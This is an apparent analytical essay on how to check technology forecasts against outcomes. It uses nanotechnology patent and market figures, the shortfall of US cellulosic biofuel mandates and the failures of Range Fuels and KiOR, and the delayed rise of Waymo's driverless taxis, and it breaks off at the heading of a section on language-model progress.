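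The forecast had no date or figures. "Short" can reasonably mean less than the ten years or so that robots and enzymes took, but "steep" can be compared only with the first boom. The forecast also fitted most possible outcomes, since a quick recovery would show that funding and demand had softened the cycle, and a slow one would be an ordinary double boom. Only a permanent decline would clearly have contradicted it.

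The recession may also explain part of the slump. International patent applications of all kinds fell in 2009, so some of that year's dip probably had nothing to do with nanotechnology. But the recession cannot explain the decline in the broader European code, which started four years earlier.

### How the forecast turned out

*Nanotechnology published patent applications in EPO*, from the nanotechnology statistics website StatNano, gives yearly counts for the European Patent Office up to 2024. Each growth rate below is the yearly average since the previous row.

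| Year of publication | All countries | Growth per year | US, Japan and Germany | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 325 | | 226 | |
| 2007 | 920 | 19% | 509 | 14% |
| 2009 | 962 | 2% | 502 | −1% |
| 2010 | 1,167 | 21% | 697 | 39% |
| 2017 | 1,633 | 5% | 704 | 0% |
| 2024 | 3,112 | 10% | 1,132 | 7% |

Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the inventor first files it, so the flat years from 2007 to 2009 reflect inventions from roughly 2005 to 2008. Growth resumed in 2010, two years before Schmoch and Thielmann published. StatNano's *Nanotechnology published patent applications in USPTO* reports that a wider count of American applications fell by 5% in 2009 and passed its old peak a year later. On these figures, the slump was a short pause and did not mean the end of nanotechnology.

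There is less evidence of the forecast "second steep growth". Patenting in the three countries whose slowdown had prompted the question jumped by 39% in 2010, then stayed flat for seven years. Part of that jump may reflect a change in classification, because the European Patent Office was expanding its official nanotechnology class at about that time. Worldwide growth was 5% a year between 2010 and 2017, about a quarter of its pace in the first boom. It has since doubled to about 10%, with China and South Korea accounting for half of the increase.

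Patent applications of all kinds have also increased. Nanotechnology made up 2.8% of published applications at the American and European patent offices in the first nine months of 2019, according to StatNano, and 3.15% in 2024. If the rest of 2019 was similar, nanotechnology applications grew by about 41% over those five years and all applications by about 26%. A forecast that nanotechnology would keep pace with patents in general would have been only slightly too low.

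Publications slowed while patents were speeding up, the reverse of the order in Schmoch's model. StatNano's *Nanotechnology Publications* counted 230,000 nanotechnology articles in 2022, after average growth of 12.6% a year since 2000. StatNano's *Top 10 Countries by Nanotechnology Publications in 2024* (2025) reported provisional growth of only about 4% in 2024, with China producing 46% of the articles. StatNano later counted 260,026 articles for 2024, nearly 9% of all articles in the Web of Science database. An observer who used publications as a leading indicator in 2012 would have correctly expected patents to recover, but would now expect another slowdown.

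Sales forecasts can be checked only where two estimates seem to cover the same products. According to Nanowerk, Lux expected sales of pure nanomaterials to grow from $413 million in 2005 to $3.6 billion in 2010. Schmoch and Thielmann cite figures from another firm, Frost & Sullivan, of $0.4 billion in 2005 and $1.4 billion in 2010. The starting points nearly match, so the definitions are probably similar. If so, Lux's forecast was about two and a half times too high, though sales still more than tripled in five years.

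Whether the trillion-dollar forecasts came true depends on how the market is defined. The National Science Foundation's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, a 2014 press release, announced that the market had reached $1 trillion two years early. It relied on a survey by Lux, one of the firms that had counted the value of whole products. GMT8 Press' *White Paper* (2025) reports that a Chinese white paper put the market at $1.5 trillion by the end of 2025. If that figure is comparable, the market was still far below the $2.6 trillion that Lux had forecast for 2014.

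### What arrived, and who can claim it

Chips are nanotechnology's largest success, if they count as nanotechnology. Manufacturers were making parts smaller than 100 nanometres by the early 2000s, so almost the whole semiconductor industry met the official definition. But chipmakers had been shrinking their parts since the 1960s and would have continued whatever the work was called. Including semiconductors nearly doubled Cientifica's forecast of the nanotechnology market in 2015, from $1.5 trillion to $2.95 trillion.

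Batteries are a clearer case of small size solving a problem. Lithium iron phosphate is a cheap and durable battery material, but it conducts electricity poorly and lithium moves through it slowly. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a particle one-tenth as wide charges in about a hundredth of the time. Manufacturers therefore use very fine particles coated with carbon. Most buyers of an electric car with such a battery would not think of it as a nanotechnology product.

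The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 depended on nanotechnology more directly. Enzymes in the body quickly destroy bare RNA, and it does not easily enter cells. The vaccine makers enclosed it in fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide, which protect it and carry it inside. In 2012 Schmoch and Thielmann counted medical preparations under biotechnology, one of the areas where their figures showed patents falling. Less than ten years later, that area produced nanotechnology's best-known product.

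Companies are submitting more medical products that use nanotechnology to the US Food and Drug Administration for review, so the agency now spends $11 million to $12 million a year on nanotechnology, up from just under $8 million. The share of the American programme that goes to applications, devices and systems rose from under 24% in 2016 to over 38% in 2024. That fits Schmoch's description of a second boom, in which work moves from exploration to specific uses.

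Other promising materials are not yet cheap to produce. Metal-organic frameworks are crystals full of tiny pores that can trap gases or water. Chemists have made more than 100,000 kinds since the late 1980s, and three of the field's pioneers won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2025. A few frameworks are on sale for capturing carbon dioxide or collecting water from air, but companies are still working out how to make them on a large scale. In 2012, Schmoch and Thielmann identified the step from laboratory to factory as one of the main obstacles.

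An optimist can cite accurate figures on chips, vaccines and a trillion-dollar market, and a sceptic can answer with equally accurate figures that nanomaterials themselves are a small business and that most of the chip industry would exist anyway. StatNano's count of American patent applications in nanotechnology for 2015 fell from 36,749 to 10,956 when it changed its method. The National Science Foundation's workshop and its critics could have avoided much of the argument by naming products and tests in advance, such as the price of a kilogram of carbon nanotubes or the number of approved medicines that use nanoparticles.

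Drexler's machines are the only part of the subject with a clear outcome so far. Nobody has built a machine that assembles useful products atom by atom. Chemists have built molecules that rotate or move along a track when given energy, and three of the chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The market forecasts never included Drexler's machines because analysts could not value them, so their absence is not evidence against any of the trillion-dollar figures.

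## Cellulosic ethanol and the targets of 2007

In December 2007 the US Congress passed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which set yearly volumes for cellulosic biofuel, a motor fuel made from straw, wood or grass. The targets ran from 2010 to 2022 and ended at 16 billion gallons. Congress had named a product and a test that could prove it wrong, which nanotechnology's forecasters seldom did. Governments and investors put large sums into the field, but companies made almost none of the liquid fuel that Congress had in mind.

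Cellulosic ethanol was expected to reduce oil imports without using food crops. At the time, the United States imported much of its crude oil, and EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025) notes that people expected this to continue indefinitely. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who backed several biofuel companies, claimed that "we can replace most of our gasoline needs in 25 years with biomass", as Fortune later reported.

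### From straw to fuel

Starch and cellulose are both chains of glucose, a sugar that yeast turns into alcohol. A maize plant stores starch as food and must be able to use it quickly, so a couple of enzymes can break it down. Cellulose holds the plant up. Its glucose units are joined differently, which lets the chains pack into tight, strong bundles. These bundles sit within a mix of hemicellulose, which contains several other sugars, and lignin, a tough material that resists enzymes. Wood is about 40% cellulose, 30% hemicellulose and 30% lignin.

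The National Research Council's *Barriers to Achieving RFS2* (2011), a chapter of a report that Congress had requested, describes the extra work that this structure causes:

1. The refinery heats the material, usually with acids or alkalis, to loosen the lignin. This is expensive and often creates substances that poison the later steps.
2. Workers neutralise the chemicals and remove the poisons.
3. Three or more enzymes release glucose from the cellulose. Hemicellulose needs a different and more complex mixture.
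4. Yeast ferments the glucose, but the sugars from hemicellulose need additional microbes.
5. The refinery distils the alcohol, as it would with maize.

Cows break down cellulose with dozens of species of gut microbes, over several days. Some companies avoided enzymes by using heat. Range Fuels turned wood into gas and used a catalyst to turn the gas into alcohol, and KiOR exposed wood chips to a catalyst to make crude oil.

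### The targets and the yearly reductions

Congress wanted an industry with no commercial plant to increase its output 160-fold in twelve years, or about 53% a year. It also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to lower each year's requirement to the amount the agency expected producers to supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) lists Congress's targets and the EPA's requirements, given here in millions of gallons with the same energy as ethanol.

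| Year | Set by Congress in 2007 | EPA's final requirement | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 (later rescinded) | 2.4% |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 (struck down in court) | 2.1% |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 1.9% |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 4.1% |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 5.4% |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 5.7% |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 4.1% |
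| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 4.9% |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 4.9% |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 4.1% |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 3.9% |

Even the reduced figures were too high at first. Producers registered no cellulosic fuel in 2010 or 2011. When EPA set the 2011 figure, it wrote that volumes "could be significantly higher in 2012", but producers registered only about 20,000 gallons that year, roughly 0.2% of the requirement. In January 2013 a federal appeals court threw out the 2012 figure because the agency had favored an optimistic forecast to encourage the industry, when its job was to make a neutral one.

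The jump in 2014 came from landfill gas, not from fuel made from straw or wood. Buried paper, wood and food release methane as they rot, and landfill operators had been collecting it for decades. In July 2014 EPA decided that this gas counted as cellulosic biofuel when vehicles burned it, since most of the rotting material contains cellulose. Gas soon made up nearly the whole category. Liquid fuel reached only about 10 million gallons in 2018, about 1/700 of the volume Congress had originally required.

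Anyone who plotted the official series without knowing about this change would see a breakout. The requirement rose from 0.8 million gallons in 2013 to 840 million in 2023, equivalent to doubling every year for ten years. Production in 2023 was about 767 million gallons, according to the refiners' trade association AFPM (2024). That is less than 5% of the 16-billion-gallon target, and it is almost no evidence of whether anyone had learned to make cheap fuel from straw.

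### Range Fuels and KiOR

Range Fuels, a Colorado company that Khosla backed, broke ground on a wood-to-ethanol plant in Soperton, Georgia, in 2007. The US Energy Department promised it a $76 million grant, and the Agriculture Department guaranteed an $80 million loan. AgWired's *Georgia Cellulosic Ethanol Plant Closing* puts its total funding at over $300 million. The company planned to process 125 dry tons of wood a day at first, then 625, and finally 2,625, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *Range Fuels receives $80 million USDA loan*. People in the industry widely expected it to be among the first commercial producers, according to Bevill (2011) in *Foreclosure sale set for Range Fuels site*.

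In August 2010 Range Fuels announced that it had made methanol, a simpler alcohol than ethanol. It closed the plant in January 2011 after making a small quantity of ethanol. By then it had received $46.3 million of the grant, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Range Fuels Cellulosic Ethanol Plant Fails, U.S. Pulls Plug*. Later in 2011 the government forced it to liquidate the factory.

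Five months after Range Fuels closed its plant, KiOR, another company with Khosla's backing, raised $150 million by selling shares to the public. KiOR told investors that its demonstration unit had achieved 67 gallons of fuel per dry ton of wood, up from 17, and that a full-size plant could make fuel for less than $1.80 a gallon without subsidy. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2016), later alleged in court that KiOR had left out several assumptions behind these figures:

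- The company tested with a catalyst bought from a supplier, but planned to use its own, which gave lower yields in some tests.
- It assumed that it would replace 0.83% of the catalyst at a time when some internal documents put the rate at 7%.
- It counted fuel that it was losing to water and gas, because it expected to find a way to recover it.

Without these assumptions, some internal documents put typical yields at 44 to 55 gallons a ton. Such low yields would make the fuel much more expensive. The National Research Council estimated that suppliers would want $78 for a dry ton of forest residues. At that price, the wood for each gallon of fuel costs $1.16 if a ton yields 67 gallons, and $1.77 if it yields 44. If the fuel is to cost $1.80 a gallon, the lower yield leaves three cents for all other costs.

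KiOR built a plant in Columbus, Mississippi, to make up to 13 million gallons a year, according to Biofuels Digest's *KiOR* (2016). The plant produced just over 890,000 gallons in total, about 25 days' output at the planned rate. KiOR suspended production in December 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in November 2014.

An investor who asked for a performance measure in 2011 would have seen a fourfold improvement, but KiOR ran the test itself and chose what to count. The protein and image contests were much harder to misread because people outside the competing teams held the correct answers.

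### Why a working pilot plant proved so little

Chemists already knew how to make fuel from wood, and KiOR's laboratory unit made crude oil, but scaling up caused trouble. The National Research Council explained that engineers discover many operating problems only when they build a larger plant.

Feedstock is one example. A pilot plant can run on a few clean bales, but a refinery that makes about 50 million gallons a year needs some 2,200 dry tons of material a day. At 20 tons per lorry, that means 110 lorries every day of the year. Farmers harvest straw in a few weeks, so someone has to store the rest without letting it rot. Straw is also bulky and costly to move, and it often contains soil and stones that wear out machinery.

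Enzymes were expensive too, though their cost was falling. In 2010 the Danish company Novozymes announced a product that it said would cut enzyme costs to about 50 cents per gallon of ethanol, compared with a few cents for ethanol made from maize. Enzymes were therefore improving while the industry as a whole was falling short of the 2007 targets.

Breakdowns also matter more in a commercial plant. Suppose fuel has to pass through six machines in a row, each works 90% of the time, and any one breakdown stops the line. If the breakdowns are independent, the plant runs

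0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

of the time. To run 90% of the time, it needs machines that each work more than 98% of the time. Pilot engineers can stop, clear a blockage and report the yield from the hours when everything worked. Owners of a full-size plant must make loan payments during the other hours as well.

Published cost estimates gave an early sign of these difficulties. The National Research Council collected several, including two from the government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). Dividing each cost by the plant's yearly capacity makes the estimates easier to compare.

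| Estimate | Capacity (million gallons a year) | Cost to build | Cost per gallon of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NREL, 2002 | 69.3 | $197 million | $2.84 |
| Six projects with federal funding, 2007 | 130 in total | $1.2 billion | $9.23 |
| National Academies, 2009 | 40 | $140 million | $3.50 |
| NREL, 2010 | about 50 | $380–500 million | $7.60–10.00 |

NREL's estimate roughly tripled in eight years, and general inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Both figures are for a mature plant, built after engineers have learned from earlier ones. Estimates should usually fall as a technology gets close to market and engineers learn more. The National Research Council noted that many economic studies of cellulosic ethanol already included savings that researchers expected but had not yet achieved. The cost of processing maize ethanol did fall by 40 to 50%, but that took from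 the early 1980s to 2005.

### Who warned, and on what evidence

As soon as Congress passed the law, observers could have checked its targets against the six projects that received federal funding in 2007. If all six had opened on time and run at full capacity, they would have supplied 130 million gallons, enough for the 2010 target but only about half of the 2011 one. The government's own Energy Information Administration had forecast a shortfall since 2007, according to *National Academy of Sciences* (2012), a commentary by the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group. The energy writer Robert Rapier published a severe critique of Range Fuels early in 2010, about a year before its plant closed, according to Biofuels Digest's *The Range Fuels failure*.

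The most thorough warning came in October 2011 from a committee of sixteen experts. The National Research Council's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2011) concluded that, without major innovation or a change of policy, the country was "unlikely" to reach 16 billion gallons in 2022. No commercially viable refinery existed. Meeting the target would require building 200 to 350, or one every 11 to 20 days for eleven years, at a cost of at least $50 billion.

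The committee also compared what a refinery could afford to pay for a ton of material with what suppliers would accept. With oil at $111 a barrel and no subsidy, a refinery could pay $25 for a ton of maize stalks that farmers would sell for $92. At 70 gallons a ton, the $67 gap was 96 cents a gallon. The gap for switchgrass grown in the Midwest was $1.51 a gallon. A federal tax credit of $1.01 a gallon would cover the gap for stalks and straw but not for switchgrass or other energy grasses. The country could not reach the target on crop residues and rubbish alone. The credit was also due to expire in 2012, before any refinery begun in 2011 could have used it.

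The mandate also didn't guarantee customers. When EPA lowered the requirement, fuel companies could buy credits from the agency instead of cellulosic fuel. A credit cost $3 minus the wholesale price of gasoline, or 25 cents, whichever was higher. In the committee's example, gasoline costs $2.10 a gallon and cellulosic fuel costs $3.50. A company would pay an extra $1.40 to use the cellulosic fuel but only 90 cents for a credit, so it would buy the credit.

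On the day the report came out, Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack said he still expected the country to meet the target, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Meeting cellulosic biofuel mandate in doubt* (2011). Jeremy Martin, who worked on fuel policy at the Union of Concerned Scientists, was "surprised, taken aback and impressed" by the committee's frankness. In *The National Academy Offers a Bracing Assessment of the Renewable Fuel Standard* (2011), he called the committee's verdict on the mandate the elephant in the room, which suggests that many specialists already had doubts.

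The committee was right, and its forecast is easy to score because it included a quantity and a date. It did not include a probability, and by 2011 the forecast was not especially difficult to make. The committee counted the plants needed and the years left to build them, rather than arguing, as Newcomb did, that a technology was impossible.

Cheap oil probably discouraged later projects, but it was not the first problem for Range Fuels and KiOR. They struggled to make the fuel at all, and they closed their plants when oil still cost roughly $90 to $110 a barrel. After 2014, with American shale production booming, oil fell below $50. The committee had found that cellulosic fuel would break even without subsidy only at an oil price somewhere between $111 and $191.

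Investment gave the opposite signal from the committee's. Public and private money was still arriving in 2011, and KiOR's share sale succeeded even though Range Fuels had just failed. Patents and papers on fuel from plant fibre had also multiplied since the mid-2000s, and researchers kept publishing after the companies closed. These counts reflected real work on enzymes and pretreatment, but they could not show whether a full-size plant would run. Gallons sold and the estimated cost of the next plant were better guides.

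### The field in 2025 and 2026

Gas from rotting waste still makes up most of the category, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), and the agency expects this to continue through 2027. The number of vehicles that can burn the gas now limits its growth. Even with gas included, production fell short of the requirements in 2024 and 2025, and EPA lowered them for both years. It has set requirements of 1.36 billion gallons for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027. Because these figures mostly measure gas, they don't show that cellulosic ethanol has entered the second half of Schmoch's double boom.

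Some liquid fuel does come from cellulose. Maize ethanol plants can also ferment the fibre in the kernels. The Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group, reported rapid recent growth in this practice. In Brazil, the sugar company Raízen opened a large plant in 2024 that makes ethanol from crushed sugarcane stalks. In both cases the fibre is already at the factory, so nobody has to gather it from fields. The chemical company DuPont tried to collect maize stalks for ethanol in Iowa and closed its plant in 2017. The German company Verbio bought the plant and now uses the stalks to make gas.

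American producers made about 16.5 billion gallons of ethanol in 2025, nearly all of it from maize starch. That total is slightly more than Congress had wanted them to make from cellulose by 2022.

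## Self-driving cars, 2015 to 2026

Between 2015 and 2018, car and technology companies made easily checked promises about self-driving cars and kept almost none of them. By 2023 many observers had concluded that the field had failed. Then Waymo, which began as a Google project, grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week to 500,000 in under three years.

The field's central problem is to carry passengers through ordinary traffic without a human driver. A self-driving car detects the objects around it with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, software identifies each object, predicts where it will move and chooses the car's path. Companies test their cars with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who takes over when the software makes a mistake. A driverless car has no safety driver on board, though staff may still help it remotely.

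### The promises of 2015 to 2018

| Company and year | Promise | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2015 | The project's head said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence | About 2019 | A few hundred people near Phoenix could hail cars, nearly always with a safety driver |
| BMW, 2016 | A fully autonomous car in production | 2021 | None |
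| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels or pedals, in large numbers | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most of its rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Almost none, and Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
| Tesla, 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| General Motors (GM), 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
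| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | A fleet of several hundred cars |

Some of these services did arrive, but late. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked 20 such predictions by senior executives. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that 18 had fallen due and none had come true, even late. He does not count a service as driverless if remote staff help the cars, so a more lenient judge might accept that a few of the predictions came true.

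Demonstrations probably misled the optimists. American vehicles are involved in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles. A self-driving car that crashed once every 10,000 miles would crash thirty times as often, yet it would have a 99.8% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration safely.

### The verdicts of failure

In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek published an article titled "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". In it, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped start Google's self-driving project, said that hardly any other industry had spent so much on research and delivered so little. Later that month Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint venture, worth more than $7 billion in 2020. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

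Cruise's withdrawal a year later seemed to confirm that self-driving cars were stagnating. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and GM ended the business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

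In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But the order covered only Cruise's cars. Waymo was still operating and had just reported 7.1 million driverless miles.

Some of the critics' reasons were sound. They said that the cars could not handle unusual situations such as roadworks, and Waymo still has this problem. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. Waymo resumed them in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed work area near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo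 from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere.

Farley's doubts about profit have also held up so far. The division of Alphabet, Google's parent, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is not public.

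The $100 billion was much weaker evidence. It combined the spending of many companies, most of which failed, so it could not show whether the best one was still improving. Argo's closure showed only that two carmakers had lost patience. The field was in a bust in late 2022, but it was not stagnating. Cruise had begun charging for driverless rides that June, and the Chinese company Baidu did so in Wuhan and Chongqing in August.

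### Waymo's expansion

| | Paid rides a week | Driverless miles to date | US cities or areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | Very few | 65,000 | 1 |
| First half of 2023 | 10,000 | Over 1 million | 2 |
| Mid-2024 | 50,000 | 22 million | 3 |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | 71 million | 4 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 170 million | 6 |
| Spring 2026 | 500,000 | 220 million | 11 |
| Autumn 2026 | "More than half a million" | Over 300 million | 15 |

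Nearly all these figures come originally from Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the ride counts for 2023 and 2025, and FutureSearch, a forecasting site, gives those for 2026. Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026) gives the latest mileage.

Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025, then took eleven months to double again. eWeek extended the earlier trend and expected a million rides a week by early 2026. Waymo wrote in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to reach that figure by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly fall short, because FutureSearch puts the number in November at between 550,000 and 700,000. Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the daily trips that Waymo envisioned in 2018.

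California's regulator publishes more detailed figures. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, up 50% from a year earlier but only 8% above its previous peak in April.

No other American operator comes close to Waymo. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each front passenger seat. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reported in mid-2026 that Tesla's cars still had a human driver on board or in a chase car behind. Aurora sent lorries between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025, but soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the manufacturer's request.

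Chinese companies have done much better. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier. Pony.ai had more than 1,000 robotaxis by the end of that year and said its newest cars in Guangzhou earned more than they cost to run. The breakout therefore did not depend on one company. At the end of 2023, however, few people outside China were following Baidu's figures.

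### Why takeover reports were a poor guide

For years the most widely quoted performance measure was the number of miles a car drove before its safety driver had to take over. California requires companies that test with safety drivers to report these takeovers every year, and journalists used the reports to rank the companies.

| Miles per takeover in California | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,000 | 5,200 |
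| 2020 | 30,000 | 28,500 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 42,000 |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 96,000 |
| 2024 | 10,000 | No longer testing driverless taxis |

Anyone who trusted these miles-per-takeover figures would have picked the wrong company. Cruise scored more than five times as high as Waymo in 2022, but a year later it was off the road. Waymo's score was slightly worse in 2024 than in 2018, although by 2024 the company was giving more than 100,000 driverless rides a week. Waymo's 2024 score comes from a reader's comment on calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. The same comment gives a figure of 28,000 miles per takeover for Zoox, nearly three times Waymo's, even though Zoox had no paying passengers.

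Companies had a lot of control over their scores because they decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety and chose whether to test on quiet suburban roads or in city centres. The reports also left out other states, including Arizona, where Waymo opened its first driverless service.

The measure also left out a company's best driving, because a driverless car has nobody on board to take over. In a hypothetical example, a company tests for 100,000 miles on easy streets, with one takeover every 50,000 miles, and for 100,000 miles on hard streets, with one every 5,000. It reports 22 takeovers in 200,000 miles, or one every 9,100 miles. The next year its software is 50% better on both kinds of street, so the company removes the safety drivers from its cars on the easy streets. It now reports only the hard streets, where its cars go 7,500 miles between takeovers, so its score falls by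 18% even though its software has improved.

### Did miles or crash rates give an earlier signal?

Driverless miles were the earlier signal. Waymo's total grew from 65,000 in September 2020 to a million in early 2023, and to 7.1 million by that October, the month of Cruise's accident. An observer tracking this total would have seen it rise sevenfold in about nine months, just as it was becoming common to call self-driving cars a failure. But Cruise's driverless miles had also risen, from one million in February 2023 to about five million by the autumn, so an observer could not have used the measure to tell which company would last. The measure also partly reflected the expansion itself, since a company adds miles by putting more cars on the road.

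Crash rates took longer to mean anything. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million driverless miles. At the American average of 3.3 per million, the chance of two or fewer is

e^(−3.3) × (1 + 3.3 + 3.3²/2) ≈ 36%

so a fleet no safer than ordinary cars would often have done as well. In December 2023, after 7.1 million miles, Waymo reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev, which carries a copy of a report from The Verge. That was good evidence, and it came out a month before the Los Angeles Times article.

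In the latest comparison on its safety pages, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Weekly rides had grown about fiftyfold since 2023, while the safety advantage had barely changed. An observer waiting for crash rates to improve would have missed the expansion, because crash rates were already low in 2023 and the company mainly had to add cars and cities.

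The difference is largest for the worst crashes. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo's cars had three, whoever was at fault. Waymo must report its crashes to federal regulators, and it publishes the data so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. The comparison still has important limits:

- The human figures exclude freeways, so they reveal nothing about the problem that led to California's ban.
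- Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.
- The human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so the comparison does not show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.
- The result varies by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco.
- None of the cities studied gets much snow.

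Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used that rate to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Waymo passed that distance in the summer of 2026, but other vehicles had run into its cars in at least two fatal crashes, so it needs a longer record to show that it is as safe. Observers who insisted on this evidence would have had to wait until after the expansion.

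Good crash figures did not protect Cruise either. In April 2023 it reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in its first million driverless miles. Observers might have been able to tell Cruise and Waymo apart by how often remote staff helped the cars, but neither company published that count at the time. After the accident, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The California data that Hubbard analyses show one remote-assistance stop every 204 miles for Waymo (4.9 per 1,000 miles). The two counts may not cover the same events, since a car can also ask for advice without stopping.

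Driverless miles have recently become less useful too. Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Nearly 48% of its miles had no passenger on board, up from 41%.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Few sceptics' predictions are as easy to check as those of Brooks, who spent decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

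| Prediction | Not before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, unless Waymo's launch in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 counts |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Right: there is none |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
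| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Right: they were below 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very likely right |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |

Brooks's record is far better than the executives', but the form of his predictions helped. Of the 18 about cars, only one had a latest date as well as an earliest one. That was his prediction that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, a date he now considers in "grave danger". The other 17 could be wrong only if something happened before the date he gave. A sceptic who answered "not before 2100" for every item would have done equally well on most of them so far, just as always forecasting "no tornado" could beat Finley's percentage. Brooks deserves credit for choosing dates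 near enough to be risky, and his date for ten cities was only about a year early.

His clearest mistake was about what the cars could do. He expected limited services to spread to ten cities by 2025 at the earliest, and thought a taxi able to go anywhere in even one city would take at least seven years longer. The citywide taxi came first, and by January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" one. He was much better at predicting how slowly companies would add cities than how soon the software would be good enough.

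Brooks has not fully accepted that his prediction was wrong, arguing that remote staff help Waymo's cars, whereas executives had promised cars that needed no help. A commenter on the forum thread calls this "rules lawyering". Brooks has a point about cost and reliability, though. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. But in his 2026 scorecard he also repeats the belief that robotaxis need help "every few miles", which is far more often than the California figures show for Waymo. In his January 2024 scorecard, he warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", shortly before investment in AI rose to record levels.

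In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his definition to count services with remote helpers towards the 50 cities, which makes his prediction easier to prove wrong. He still declared it correct, 18 months early. To reach 50 cities, Waymo would have to more than triple its current 15 by the end of 2027, and Hong reports that the company lists only 15 more American cities as "up next".

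## Large language models and the claims that progress had stopped, 2022 to 2026

Others besides Brooks doubted AI's prospects. At least three times since March 2022, critics, reporters and some leading researchers have suggested that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were nearing the limit of how much they could improve. They had real evidence each time, but the models improved a great deal within about a year. Some of the faults the critics described remain in late 2026.

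### Three ways to improve a language model

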